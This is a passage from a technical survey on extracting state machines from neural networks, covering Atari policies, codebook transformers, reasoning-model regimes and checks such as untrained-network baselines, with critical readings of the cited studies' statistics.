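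A three-step script shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy moves left, left and then right, and the screens between these moves are p and q. The full machine is a chain of three states. No recorded observation distinguishes the first two, because the first was followed only by p and the second only by q. Minimization can merge them into a single "left" state, which stays the same on p and moves to "right" on q. The script now looks like a rule for reacting to the screen. In a deterministic game, the screen and the step number determine each other, so both machines fit the recorded games equally well. They would differ only if the analyst showed the policy a screen at an unusual time.

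This also weakens the conclusion that the Pong policy needs no memory. One of the Pong machines in the follow-up has 383 states in a fixed sequence, so it needs memory but not observations. Its minimized version has three states, and in each of them the next state depends on the observation.

Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine and simplify only its diagram. They replace each stretch without branches with a single arrow, which leaves the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation. At each decision point, they use an attribution method to estimate which pixels determine which of two branches the machine takes. They then test whether the choice matters by removing the branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and making the machine take the most common branch instead. They leave a branch out if the machine still scores about as well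 without it.

They applied this to seven deterministic Atari games. Before pruning, the machines had between 0 and 102 decision points. Pruning removed all of them without lowering any score. One Pong machine had a single decision point, which sent it into one of three loops at the start of each round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and one loop was enough to win every point. The Ms. Pac-Man machine scored 20 points more without its decision points, even though the important pixels showed Pac-Man and a ghost, which a viewer would naturally take for a sign of strategy.

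Observations did matter in the control tasks, where the starting conditions varied. For CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a cart, pruning left two decision points. At one, the machine pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. For Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points from one machine and 19 of 249 from another, and their scores fell slightly. In randomized versions of the Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states, and the machines were hard to analyze. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether the quantization caused this or the policies had really stored many near-fixed routines.

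Pruning tests what is needed to achieve the score, which may differ from what the network does. For example, the Pong network chooses its loop by the position of the ball, but the pruned machine doesn't. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can change the policy's behaviour. Their result shows that the policies didn't need these observations to achieve their scores, but the policies may still have used them.

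The machines also varied between networks that played equally well. The 2018 study and its follow-up used slightly different networks for Bowling, and both policies scored 60. With the same code sizes, the machine had 49 states and one observation in the 2018 study, but 630 states and 552 observations in the follow-up.

### Codebooks at every layer

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, make a larger change. They add codebooks to every layer of a transformer and then retrain the whole network. Each codebook replaces an activation vector a with a sum of k vectors from its list:

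a → Σ cᵢ, summed over the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to a

The codebooks go on the attention heads, on the feedforward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately), or on both. Each part then adds its output to a running total that carries information up through the network. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the feedforward blocks still add continuous vectors to that total, so the codes carry only part of the computation.

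A codebook with 10,000 entries and k = 1 passes at most 14 bits for each activation, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers. With k = 8 it passes at most 91 bits, which still allows more than 10²⁷ combinations. That is too many to list in a transition table, so Tamkin and colleagues interpret the codes one at a time instead of building a state machine from them.

Training starts from a finished model and minimizes the sum of the model's ordinary prediction loss and the squared distance between each activation and the codes that replace it. The original weights need to be retrained too. A 24-layer language model with codebooks on its attention heads correctly predicted about 46% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) in Wikipedia text. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell to 31%.

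Even with retraining, the codebooks lower accuracy. The 24-layer model, with 410 million parameters, reached 50.5% accuracy after fine-tuning without codebooks. With codebooks on the attention heads, it reached 46.7% at k = 8, about the same as a model with 160 million parameters, and 48.4% at k = 64. With codebooks on the feedforward blocks, it reached only 42.5% at k = 100, but this rose to 48.5% when the researchers split each activation into 16 pieces with separate codebooks.

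#### The finite-state test

To check the codes against a known answer, Tamkin and colleagues generated data from a random machine with 100 states. Each state has ten possible successors, all equally likely. They wrote each state as two digits and trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next digit. Because the successors are random, even a perfect network would get many digits wrong, so a better measure is how often the transitions in its generated text are valid.

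| Codebooks | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| attention heads, k = 1 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| attention heads and feedforward blocks, k = 1 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| attention heads and feedforward blocks, k = 16 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| attention heads and feedforward blocks, k = 128 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

In the last three feedforward blocks of the network in the third row, they found codes that respond to particular states. One code, for example, responds to the 0 in state 40 but not to other 0s. These state codes identified their states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. In later layers, states often shared a code if the network made similar predictions after them.

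The researchers then replaced the codes for the current state with those for another state. Across 500 random transitions, swapping the codes in the feedforward blocks changed the network's predictions almost entirely to those for the new state. Changing a single block, or only the attention heads, had much less effect. This is strong evidence that the modified network computes with these codes. But more than a third of its transitions are invalid, compared with about 3% for the original network, so it is a poor substitute for the original, which had learned the rule.

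#### Steering by switching codes on

In the language models, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens in a passage and picked those that seemed to track a topic. They then forced these codes on while the model generated text. In the 410-million-parameter model, the share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they replaced one code in each chosen codebook, and to 95% when they replaced all eight. For video games, the share rose from 2.5% to 55% with one code replaced and to 75% with all eight.

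A text counted if it contained a listed keyword, and the only keyword for video games was "game". The figures therefore show that the codes affect word choice, but not that the model writes sensibly about the topic. The steered stories from a smaller model were often incoherent.

### Learning with discrete states

The most thorough alteration is to train the network with discrete states from the start. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), first rounded the hidden units of a trained no-000 network, and its accuracy on the training strings dropped from 100% to 85%. When they also rounded the units during training, the network learned the rule with six discrete states, which minimized to the correct four. Its states could no longer drift on long strings. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*,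 used soft clusters that harden as the network's error falls. Their networks made fewer mistakes on the Tomita grammars than networks with rigid rounding, quantization after training or no clustering.

In a modern version, information can bypass the discrete layer. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, train a network together with a set of reference vectors and pull its hidden state towards them at each step. An LSTM could instead store all the information it needs in its separate memory vector. They consider this an advantage because it helps with long sequences, but an automaton built from the hidden states alone would miss that information.

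When a network has discrete states from the start, there is no earlier continuous network to explain, so the machine describes the network directly. But such networks are hard to train. Koul and colleagues could not get good Atari scores from them, so they inserted the codes after training a continuous network.

### Whether the altered network explains the original

The more training a network needs before it works with discrete states, the less its codes reveal about the original network. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network. Inserting the discrete layer without fine-tuning gives the best evidence about the original, because its weights are unchanged. If the network behaves the same with quantized states, it did not need the discarded detail on the inputs tested. Judging by its score, the Bowling policy behaved the same without fine-tuning. The Breakout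 policy did not, so the machine extracted from it mostly describes the fine-tuned network.

Equal scores are not enough to carry a conclusion back to the original. The pruned Pong machine also scores 21, although it plays differently. A better comparison gives both networks the same recorded histories and compares their outputs step by step. If they play separate games instead, one different action can put them in different situations, and the later steps are no longer comparable. For networks that output probabilities, one measure is the average divergence

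D = (1/n) Σₜ Σₐ p(a | hₜ) log [p(a | hₜ) / q(a | hₜ)]

where hₜ is one of n recorded histories, p(a | hₜ) is the original network's probability for output a, and q(a | hₜ) is the altered network's. D is zero only if the two networks agree completely on these histories. The fine-tuning of Koul and colleagues aims at this kind of agreement, but the results they report are scores. Codebook training rewards correct predictions instead, so it can move the network away from the original by improving it. On a set of children's stories, the pretrained model had a loss of 1.82, and the version with codebooks reached 1.66. Fine-tuning without codebooks reached 1.57, so a fair test also needs that network as a control, to separate the effect of the codes from the effect of further training.

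The comparison should report rare situations separately, such as the cleared board in Breakout, because an average can hide the cases that matter. It should also include long inputs and histories outside the recorded games, and check whether the altered network repeats the original's mistakes. If the machine picks the same action as the altered network 99% of the time, and the altered network agrees with the original 98% of the time on the same histories, the machine and the original are guaranteed to agree only 97% of the time. Because small disagreements can add up in this way, it is safer to compare the machine with the original directly.

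Close agreement would justify using the machine to predict the original network's behaviour. It would not show that the original has the same internal states, because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. To show that the states match, the analyst would have to find the same distinctions in the original's latent states, then intervene on the unaltered network to show that changing those states changes its output as the machine predicts.

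## Transformers and other large pretrained models

A recurrent network carries its latent state from symbol to symbol, so the analyst knows which vector to quantize. With a transformer, the analyst first has to decide what to treat as a state, and the extracted machine depends on that decision.

### What could count as a state

A transformer predicts each token from the whole prefix. In practice, the software stores some intermediate results for each position, and attention reads them at later steps. This store is a latent state, because together with the next token it determines what the network does next. But it gains an entry with every token and keeps the old entries separate, so two different prefixes almost never produce the same store. A transition table built on it would need a row for every prefix.

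Position information can also give different activations to histories that require the same response. Most transformers mark each token with its position, because attention alone captures little about order. Under the rule against three 0s in a row, the prefixes 10 and 0110 are equivalent, but the last 0 is in position 2 in the first and position 4 in the second. Their activations will normally differ, even in a network that follows the rule perfectly.

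Analysts therefore use a substitute for the state. The simplest is the activation at the last position in one layer, but this can leave out facts that matter later. If a story names a character in its first line, the vector at line forty may not contain the name, because later positions can get it from line one through attention. For long texts, analysts often keep one vector per sentence. This makes the sequence shorter and easier to read, but the time step is the analyst's choice and may not match any unit of the network's computation.

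*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai et al., 2025) ignores the activations and defines a language model's states by behaviour, as Myhill and Nerode did for regular languages. Two prefixes share a state if the model's probabilities for the entire rest of the text differ by less than a tolerance ε. These groups of prefixes can overlap, a problem that also arises when CrySSMEx compares cells.

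Hu and colleagues argue that a model's limited size forces many prefixes to share a state, because a model with d parameters can encode at most about e^d distinguishable sets of predictions, while the number of prefixes grows exponentially with length. But with a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the prefixes outnumber e^d only once they are about 87 million tokens long, so the argument doesn't show that any two prefixes of ordinary length share a state.

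Their experiment is better evidence, though it is tiny. They trained a transformer with about 14,000 parameters on a sliding puzzle with 120 legal positions and three moves, then compared the possible continuations directly. After training, there were 65% to 91% fewer states than prefixes. But before training, almost all prefixes shared one state, because the network gave every move nearly the same probability everywhere. A small number of states is therefore not in itself a sign of learning. Hu and colleagues consider this kind of enumeration infeasible for real language models.

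### A recurrent stand-in for an encoder

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024), an early attempt, used the small regular languages familiar from work on recurrent networks. It studied encoders, transformers that read a whole string at once and then classify it. A special marker precedes the string, and the classifier uses the final layer's activation at that marker. Zhang and colleagues treat this activation as the state after the string. They acknowledge that the encoder never moves from one such state to the next; if the string gains a symbol, the encoder computes a new activation from scratch.

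To get transitions, they train a recurrent network to imitate the encoder. They call it a deterministic continuous-state automaton. The recurrent network has to reproduce the encoder's verdicts and also end each string near the encoder's activation. Its training minimizes

L = L_verdict + α Σₓ ‖r(x) − s(x)‖₁

where L_verdict penalizes different verdicts, r(x) is the encoder's activation for string x, s(x) is the recurrent network's final state, and α sets the balance between the two aims. The recurrent network also uses an exact copy of the encoder's classifier. Zhang and colleagues then apply the L* method of Weiss and colleagues to this stand-in and obtain a DFA.

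They tested 16 languages, with on the order of 1,000 strings for each, about half of them in the language. The main experiments used a version of BERT, an encoder, with vectors of only 32 numbers. The first column of figures below gives the encoder's accuracy. The other two give the encoder's agreement with its recurrent stand-in and with the final DFA.

| Language | Encoder's accuracy | Agreement with stand-in | Agreement with DFA |
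|---|---|---|---|
| repetitions of aa; repetitions of abab; Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7; binary multiples of 2 and of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| brackets nested up to 2 deep | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| brackets nested up to 4 deep | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| binary multiples of 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
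| binary multiples of 5 | 51.4% | 70.3% | 72.2% |

The encoder failed to learn the last five languages. Each requires a running count or remainder that depends on symbols throughout the string. Multiples of 2 and 4 are easier because the last one or two binary digits determine the answer. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work by Michael Hahn showing that self-attention cannot handle such periodic languages at every input length unless the number of layers or attention heads grows with that length.

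When the encoder learned the language perfectly, the extracted DFA was also perfect. This is reassuring but not very informative, because any method that recovers the true rule would get the same score. For brackets nested up to four deep, Zhang and colleagues describe the DFA as completely correct, while the encoder was right on only 95.6% of strings. As with the ten-state grammar of the 1990s, the extraction recovered the language but left out the network's mistakes.

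The scores on the unlearned languages are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compare them with 50%, the score for random guessing. But if the encoder rejects three-quarters of the strings, a machine that rejects everything will agree with it 75% of the time. The fair baseline is the frequency of the encoder's more common output, which the published scores don't include. This may also explain the 99.6% for parity. An encoder that gave nearly every string the same output would score about 50% on a balanced test, and a one-state machine would match it almost perfectly.

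The parity result raises another problem. The DFA is supposed to describe the recurrent stand-in, which agreed with the encoder only half the time. If all the scores come from the same strings, the DFA and the stand-in can agree on at most 50.3% of them. In that case, the DFA that L* produced does not describe the network it was extracted from, and its close match with the encoder must have some other cause.

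The extracted machines had around 30 states when the encoder learned poorly, although three are enough to recognize multiples of 3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers memorize particular sequences, and contrast it with the small machines extracted from recurrent networks. But Dave and colleagues obtained machines with over 200 states when they applied L* to recurrent networks trained on Tomita 5. The extra states that Zhang and colleagues found could come from the encoder, the stand-in or L* itself.

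Without the match between activations, agreement fell from 76% to 51% on Tomita 6 and from 97% to 93% on Tomita 3. Other encoders and other kinds of recurrent stand-in gave similar results on four Tomita grammars, with perfect scores on grammars 1 and 7 and scores of 66% to 75% on grammar 5. The method therefore works on easy languages, but it describes a recurrent stand-in for the transformer and can't show that the transformer itself moves through the same states.

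### Graphs of reasoning steps

Work on large language models has moved from formal languages to chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The aim is to find a few recurring kinds of step and the order in which they occur, because there is no correct automaton to recover.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied three models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They collected answers to questions from six data sets covering mathematics, factual knowledge and common sense, and used markers in the text to split each answer into steps. If Xₜ is the matrix of token activations in step t, with one row per token, they add up

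Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + XₜᵀXₜ

and describe the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of Gₜ, which measure how far the activations so far extend in their main directions. K-means sorts these descriptions into five states, and counting the moves between them gives a transition matrix.

The clusters look well separated in two-dimensional plots. Yu and colleagues read the steps in each cluster, named the cluster (for example, "problem framing" or "answer synthesis"), and checked how early or late its steps usually came. They regard the consistent order as support for the names.

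Much of this order follows from the formula. XₜᵀXₜ has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it can never lower an eigenvalue of Gₜ. The eigenvalues sum to the total squared length of all token vectors so far, which grows with the amount of text. Early steps therefore tend to have smaller eigenvalues than late steps, whatever they contain. K-means would find early and late clusters even if someone shuffled the steps of each answer before computing Gₜ.

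Eigenvalues also carry no information about direction, which probably holds much of an activation's meaning. Two steps whose activations spread by the same amounts but in different directions have the same eigenvalues.

The names of the states don't fit their order very well either. For the Llama model on questions about social situations, Yu and colleagues describe a typical path from scenario description to option evaluation to answer synthesis, but in their table of clusters, answer synthesis usually comes third and scenario description fourth. The transition matrix validly summarizes how the measurements change over an answer, but the evidence that its states are kinds of reasoning is weak.

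*Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) also builds graphs from clustered hidden states, but measures their overall shape in three ways. Cycles are returns to an earlier node, which might reflect a model going back to check its work. The diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between nodes that can reach each other, and Minegishi and colleagues interpret a large one as a sign of wider exploration. The small-world index is high when neighbouring nodes are tightly linked and any node can be reached in a few steps. Its calculation ignores the direction of the arrows, so it describes which states are connected but not their order.

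All these measures depend on where the cell boundaries lie. Suppose an answer passes through states A, B, A and C. If every arrow has length 1, the graph has one cycle and a diameter of 2, the distance from B to C. If a finer clustering puts the two visits to A in separate cells, the path becomes A₁, B, A₂, C, which has no cycle and a diameter of 3. The model's answer hasn't changed, but it appears to return to an earlier idea in the first graph and to progress steadily in the second.

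Answer length also affects the number of cycles. If an answer has more steps than there are clusters, at least one cluster must appear more than once. Models trained for reasoning usually write much longer answers than other models, so they can produce more cycles for that reason alone. A fair comparison needs answers of similar length and a range of cluster counts.

### Persistent regimes in reasoning models

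*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested its states more thoroughly. It compared four ordinary language models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further for reasoning. The models answered questions from three mathematics problem sets and one general knowledge test.

Their method puts steps in the same state, or regime, when the activations change in a similar way, whereas clustering normally groups vectors that are close together.

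1. Split each answer into sentences and save the activation at the last token of each, from one layer.
2. Train a small encoder to compress these activations so that neighbouring sentences in an answer end up close together.
3. Fit a set of regimes, each with its own rule for predicting the next compressed vector z from the current one.
4. Choose the number of regimes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

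The rule for regime s is

z(t+1) = Aₛ z(t) + bₛ + noise

and a transition matrix gives the probability of moving from each regime to each other one. This is like a hidden Markov model in which every hidden state governs a movement as well as an output.

The table lists each ordinary model first, then its reasoning version. Rarely used states count for less in the number of states in use, so that number need not be whole. "Structure" measures how far the transition matrix is from one in which every move is equally likely. The last column is an additional calculation, explained below.

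| Model | States in use | Chance of staying | Structure | Chance of staying − 1/states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Qwen, 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.61 |

Despite the title, persistence hardly changed in two of the four pairs. Harrasse and colleagues rely more on structure, which rose in all four, and interpret the rise as more differentiated transitions. But this measure contains very little information about moves between different states. With K states, it adds up the amounts by which the probabilities in a row exceed 1/K. If only the probability of staying exceeds 1/K, the row's score is

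chance of staying − 1/K

however the remaining probability is divided among the other states. The last column applies this formula to the averages in the table, and it reproduces all eight reported values to within 0.02. The rise in structure therefore adds almost nothing to the first two columns. It reflects more states in two Qwen models, longer stays in Llama, and a little of both in the largest pair.

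The number of states may depend on the amount of text. BIC tends to select more states with more data, so longer answers could lead to more states even if the underlying process were the same.

A better comparison fixes the number of regimes at five and uses only problems that both versions solved, so the difference can't come from the number of regimes or from one version giving more correct answers. On about 1,100 school mathematics problems, the average stay in one regime was 2.9 sentences for the ordinary version of the 14B Qwen model and 8.7 for the reasoning version. On a similar set, the average for the 1.5B model rose from 2.2 to 4.7. The difference could still come partly from writing style. If a reasoning model uses ten short sentences where the ordinary model uses three long ones, the same stage of work takes more sentences.

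#### Changing the layer, the unit and the method

A common objection to such graphs is that they depend on the layer, how the text is divided, and the clustering method. When Harrasse and colleagues varied several of these choices, the contrast between ordinary and reasoning models was more stable than the individual states.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| other layers | contrast visible at most depths, but noisy in early layers and weaker in very late ones |
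| principal component analysis instead of the trained encoder | contrast remains, but the regimes are more fragmented and last less long |
| an encoder trained without the preference for neighbouring sentences | reasoning models still stay longer in all 12 comparisons |
| no built-in preference for staying in a regime | number of states in use changes by at most 0.10 |
| sentences in random order | shorter stays, and regimes predict worse than a single linear rule |

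These results are evidence that neither the encoder nor the fitting procedure created the persistence. However, the dependence on the projection makes a conclusion such as "this model has five reasoning states" unreliable. The choice of layer also needs care. Harrasse and colleagues recommend middle layers, arguing that activations in the final layers mostly reflect the next token. But the detailed results behind the model comparison come from late layers, such as layer 31 of the 32-layer Llama model.

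All the checks in the table keep the sentence as the unit. Harrasse and colleagues considered single tokens too fine, and found that averaging over a sentence's tokens separated the regimes less well than using its last token. They could have tested whether the longer stays depend on sentence length by dividing the answers into blocks of equal numbers of tokens.

The shuffling test shows that the order of sentences matters, but almost any coherent text would pass it, since neighbouring sentences usually share a subject. The prediction scores also cast some doubt on the claim that reasoning training creates a richer set of regimes. In the unshuffled answers, switching between regimes explained 4 to 12 percentage points more of the variance than a single linear rule did. This gain was larger for the ordinary model than for its reasoning version in all six comparisons on the two main sets of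 mathematics problems.

Harrasse and colleagues also report that the regimes are similar across data sets, with transition matrices scoring at least 0.85 out of 1 for similarity on three of the four. High scores are easy to reach when most sentences stay in the same regime. Two four-state matrices that both stay in the same state 80% of the time would score 0.80 even if, in every row, the other 20% went to different states in the two matrices.

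#### Steering with the regimes

A state graph is more convincing if it predicts the effect of changing the network. When Harrasse and colleagues randomly reassigned the fitted rules to different regimes, predictions became worse. This shows that the rules differ from each other, but the test changed only the statistical model, not the language model.

Another experiment did change the language model's activations. Every 20 tokens, the researchers matched the ordinary model's activation to one of the regimes of its reasoning version, then pushed the activation slightly towards the regime most likely to come next. They tested this steering on problems that the ordinary model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, the 1.5B Qwen model solved 60% of 50 school mathematics problems within eight attempts, and the Llama model solved 46% of 30. Success rates on the other data sets ranged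 from 22% to 33%.

The success rate without steering is zero because the researchers chose problems with no successes. But a model that solves a problem one time in ten fails eight attempts in a row 43% of the time, and it would succeed at least once in eight new attempts 57% of the time. The effect of steering is therefore unclear without a second set of unsteered attempts. A push of the same size in a random direction would also help to show whether the regimes matter. The most likely next regime is normally the current one, so the experiment provides little evidence about transitions between regimes.

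The regimes may still be useful for picking out promising answers. Harrasse and colleagues scored the first quarter of each of four attempts, continued the best one and generated new attempts. This beat a standard method of voting among complete answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, with an average gain of 4.5 percentage points across all 12. The score combined the regimes with other signals from the encoder, so the improvement is not due to the regimes alone.

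### Eight symbols for a video model

The same approach can be applied to models that don't process text. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026), a preprint, fits a codebook to V-JEPA 2, a video encoder already trained to predict the latent representation of hidden parts of a video. The encoder's weights stay fixed while the probe learns a projection from 1,024 dimensions to 256 and a codebook with eight entries, five of which remained in use.

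Liu used short clips of five activities and compared them in pairs. Each clip gives 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames. Each vector gets a symbol, and the clip gets the most common symbol among its vectors. Symbol 5 was the most common for every activity.

| Contrast | First activity | Second activity | Reported information |
|---|---|---|---|
| type of grip | archery: 100% symbol 5 | bowling: 90% symbol 5, 10% symbol 4 | 0.036 |
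| shape of object | kite flying: 90% symbol 5, 10% symbol 4 | high jump: 100% symbol 5 | 0.036 |
| timing of movement | marching: 70% symbol 5, 20% symbol 4, 10% symbol 3 | archery: 100% symbol 5 | 0.117 |

The last column measures how much the symbol reveals about the activity. Liu reports it in bits, with a maximum of 3 for eight symbols, but the values match the percentages only if they are calculated with natural logarithms. In bits, they should be 0.052 and 0.169. The maximum for this test should also be 1 bit, because there are only two activities to distinguish, so the symbols provide about 5% to 17% of the information needed.

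Liu interprets this as a graded difference, in which the activities share most of their structure in the latent space but differ in how often they produce the less common symbols. Even if this is right, the result is not a grammar, because each clip has only one symbol and therefore no transitions to count. Building a machine would require a symbol for each moment of the clip and a test of whether the current symbol helps to predict the next.

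Even the graded difference is uncertain, because there were only about ten clips of each activity, so 10% is one clip. The contrasts for grip and shape each depend on a single unusual clip, which would fall in one group or the other under any shuffling of the labels. For marching, three unusual clips all fell in the same group, which would happen by chance about 21% of the time. Liu reports p-values of about 0.0001 or less, but acknowledges that the tests treat patches from the same clip as independent.

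The comparison with random noise doesn't solve this. Liu reports that the information in real clips is at least 3.6 million times the noise level. But the noise level is practically zero, and the formula adds 10⁻⁸ to it to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio is 0.036 divided by 10⁻⁸.

Liu also claims that any structure in the symbols must come from the encoder's training, because the encoder is frozen. Freezing does mean the encoder can't have adapted to the codebook. But the clips also differ in background, colour and number of people, and even an encoder with random weights could pass some of these differences on to the symbols. Testing the claim requires running the same probe on an untrained encoder.

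The codebook can add structure of its own, since it divides even a smooth cloud of points into cells. Liu accepts this possibility. In the preliminary experiments, two of the three codebook settings collapsed, assigning almost all vectors the same symbol. In an earlier version that averaged the patches at each moment, the contrast for grip was not significant (p = 0.357). These experiments all used the same frozen encoder, but the result still depended on the probe.

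Researchers also tend to use post hoc codebooks for language models to study things other than transitions between states. The cross-layer codebook mentioned earlier is an example. An analyst could use its codes as states, but would still have to record which code follows which in the text and test whether the current code is enough to predict the next.

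## Checking that the rules belong to the network

K-means divides any set of vectors into K cells, and counting the moves between cells always gives a table. A tidy state machine built from that table is therefore weak evidence that the network follows the machine's rules. The checks below each rule out one other explanation, and are ordered roughly from easiest to most demanding.

| Check | Explanation it can rule out |
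|---|---|
| compare the machine with the network on new and longer strings | the machine only repeats the strings used to build it |
| repeat with other random seeds and numbers of cells | one lucky division produced the machine |
| shuffle the cell labels | the frequencies of the cells are enough to produce the score |
| extract a machine from an untrained network | the architecture supplies the states without any learning |
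| build states from the visible input alone | the cells only record the latest symbols |
| change the latent state and observe the output | the network does not use the difference between the cells |

### Agreement, repetition and shuffling

The analyst first measures fidelity on strings not used in the extraction. If the machine and the network agree on all of n random strings, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate of disagreement below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a thousand strings, that limit is about 0.3%. The bound holds only for strings drawn in the same way, with the same range of lengths. A random sample can also miss rare errors, such as the string aca11, which the network for the digits 1 to 5 wrongly accepted. A machine that outperforms its network fails this check because the two disagree, though the machine may still be useful.

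Repeating the clustering on one network, with new starting centres or a different K, shows how much the machine depends on the extraction. If the analyst also retrains the network from new random weights, getting different machines is not necessarily a fault, since the networks may have learned different rules. Wang and colleagues varied both the clustering and the initial weights in their 130 extractions per grammar, but their success rate measures only how reliably the method recovers the grammar. To judge how well a machine describes its network, the analyst also needs the machine's fidelity to that network in each trial.

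Shuffling tests whether the order of the cells matters. The analyst shuffles the recorded labels, which keeps the frequency of each cell, and builds a new table. Suppose a network spends 90% of its time in one cell. A machine that always predicts this cell will be right 90% of the time, but so will one built from shuffled labels, so the score is not evidence of a transition rule. If the machine built from the original labels scores higher than the one built from shuffled labels, the cells follow some order, but that order may come from the input strings rather than from anything the network has learned.

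### Clusters before training

Kolen (1994) showed in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* that clusters can exist before a network has learned anything. Kolen (1993) raised a separate objection in *Fool's Gold*, about sensitivity to small differences between states.

For his demonstration, Kolen used the Reber grammar, the small grammar on which Cleeremans and colleagues had trained their networks. He gave his network two hidden units, so that he could plot its states, and the update

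s(t+1) = g(Ws(t) + v(x))

where g is the sigmoid function, W is a 2×2 matrix that all letters share, and v(x) is a vector for letter x. He drew all the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and did not train them. He then ran every string of the grammar with up to eight letters through the network. The latent states formed clumps according to the last two letters.

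In the Reber grammar, the last two letters always determine the node. For example, an S after a T leads to a different node than an S after an X. States clustered by recent letters are therefore also clustered by node, and the network forms these clusters without learning the grammar. The earlier researchers had published a cluster diagram of an untrained network in 1988, with the states grouped by the latest letter. Kolen concluded that the most cited "discovery" attributed to recurrent network training did not depend on training. In his view, training may mainly adjust how the output layer uses the clusters.

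#### The contraction argument

The clusters appear because the network's updates contract the space. Suppose that, for every symbol x, the update brings any two latent states closer together:

‖f(s, x) − f(s′, x)‖ ≤ C‖s − s′‖, with C < 1

Two strings with different beginnings may leave the network in very different states. If both strings then continue with the same r symbols, each of these symbols multiplies the bound on the distance by C. With N units whose values lie between 0 and 1, two states can start at most √N apart, so after r shared symbols

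distance ≤ Cʳ√N

With two units and C = 0.5, the limit is 0.35 after two shared symbols and 0.04 after five. The states therefore reflect almost entirely the recent symbols.

This derivation comes from Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková's *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* that small weights and a squashing function such as the sigmoid are enough for contraction. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so C is below 1 whenever W stretches every distance by a factor of less than four. A random matrix like Kolen's meets this condition more than 99% of the time.

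Contraction explains why states with the same recent symbols lie close together. For separate clusters to appear, different symbols must also send the network to different regions. The space then has one region for each latest symbol, and each region contains a smaller region for each symbol that could have come before it. Kolen found the same nested pattern in a random second-order network, where each symbol has its own matrix.

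By the same argument, an untrained network is unlikely to have clusters for states that depend on symbols far back in the string. Under the no-000 rule, the last two symbols are enough to distinguish strings ending in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s as long as 000 has not occurred, but not to tell whether it has. The rule rejects 00011111 and accepts 11111111, yet a contracting network brings their states closer together with every additional 1. On Tomita grammar 5, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, no fixed number of recent symbols determines the state. Clusters that match the states of that grammar are therefore much better evidence of learning than clusters that match the Reber nodes.

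*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (Muskardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024) reports that clusters match automaton states in well-trained recurrent networks for regular languages, but that the match is substantially worse for context-free languages, which include nested brackets. How much of a match comes from training depends on how far recent symbols determine each language's states.

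#### Measuring what training adds

Tiňo and colleagues compared networks before and after training. They used K-means to divide the latent states of 16-unit networks into up to 300 cells, then predicted the next symbol from the symbol frequencies in each cell. They scored the predictions by the average surprise per symbol, which is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for giving all four symbols equal odds. They also tested variable-length Markov models, which predict from recent symbols alone and look further back only where this helps.

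| Data | Untrained network's cells | Trained network's cells | Best Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| light from a chaotic laser, reduced to four symbols | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| nested strings with two kinds of bracket | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

On the laser data, training lowered the surprise by only 0.03. An analyst who saw only the trained network's 0.14 could easily credit training with structure the network had from the start. On the nested strings, the best possible score is about 0.48, so training closed most of the gap to it. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with both baselines.

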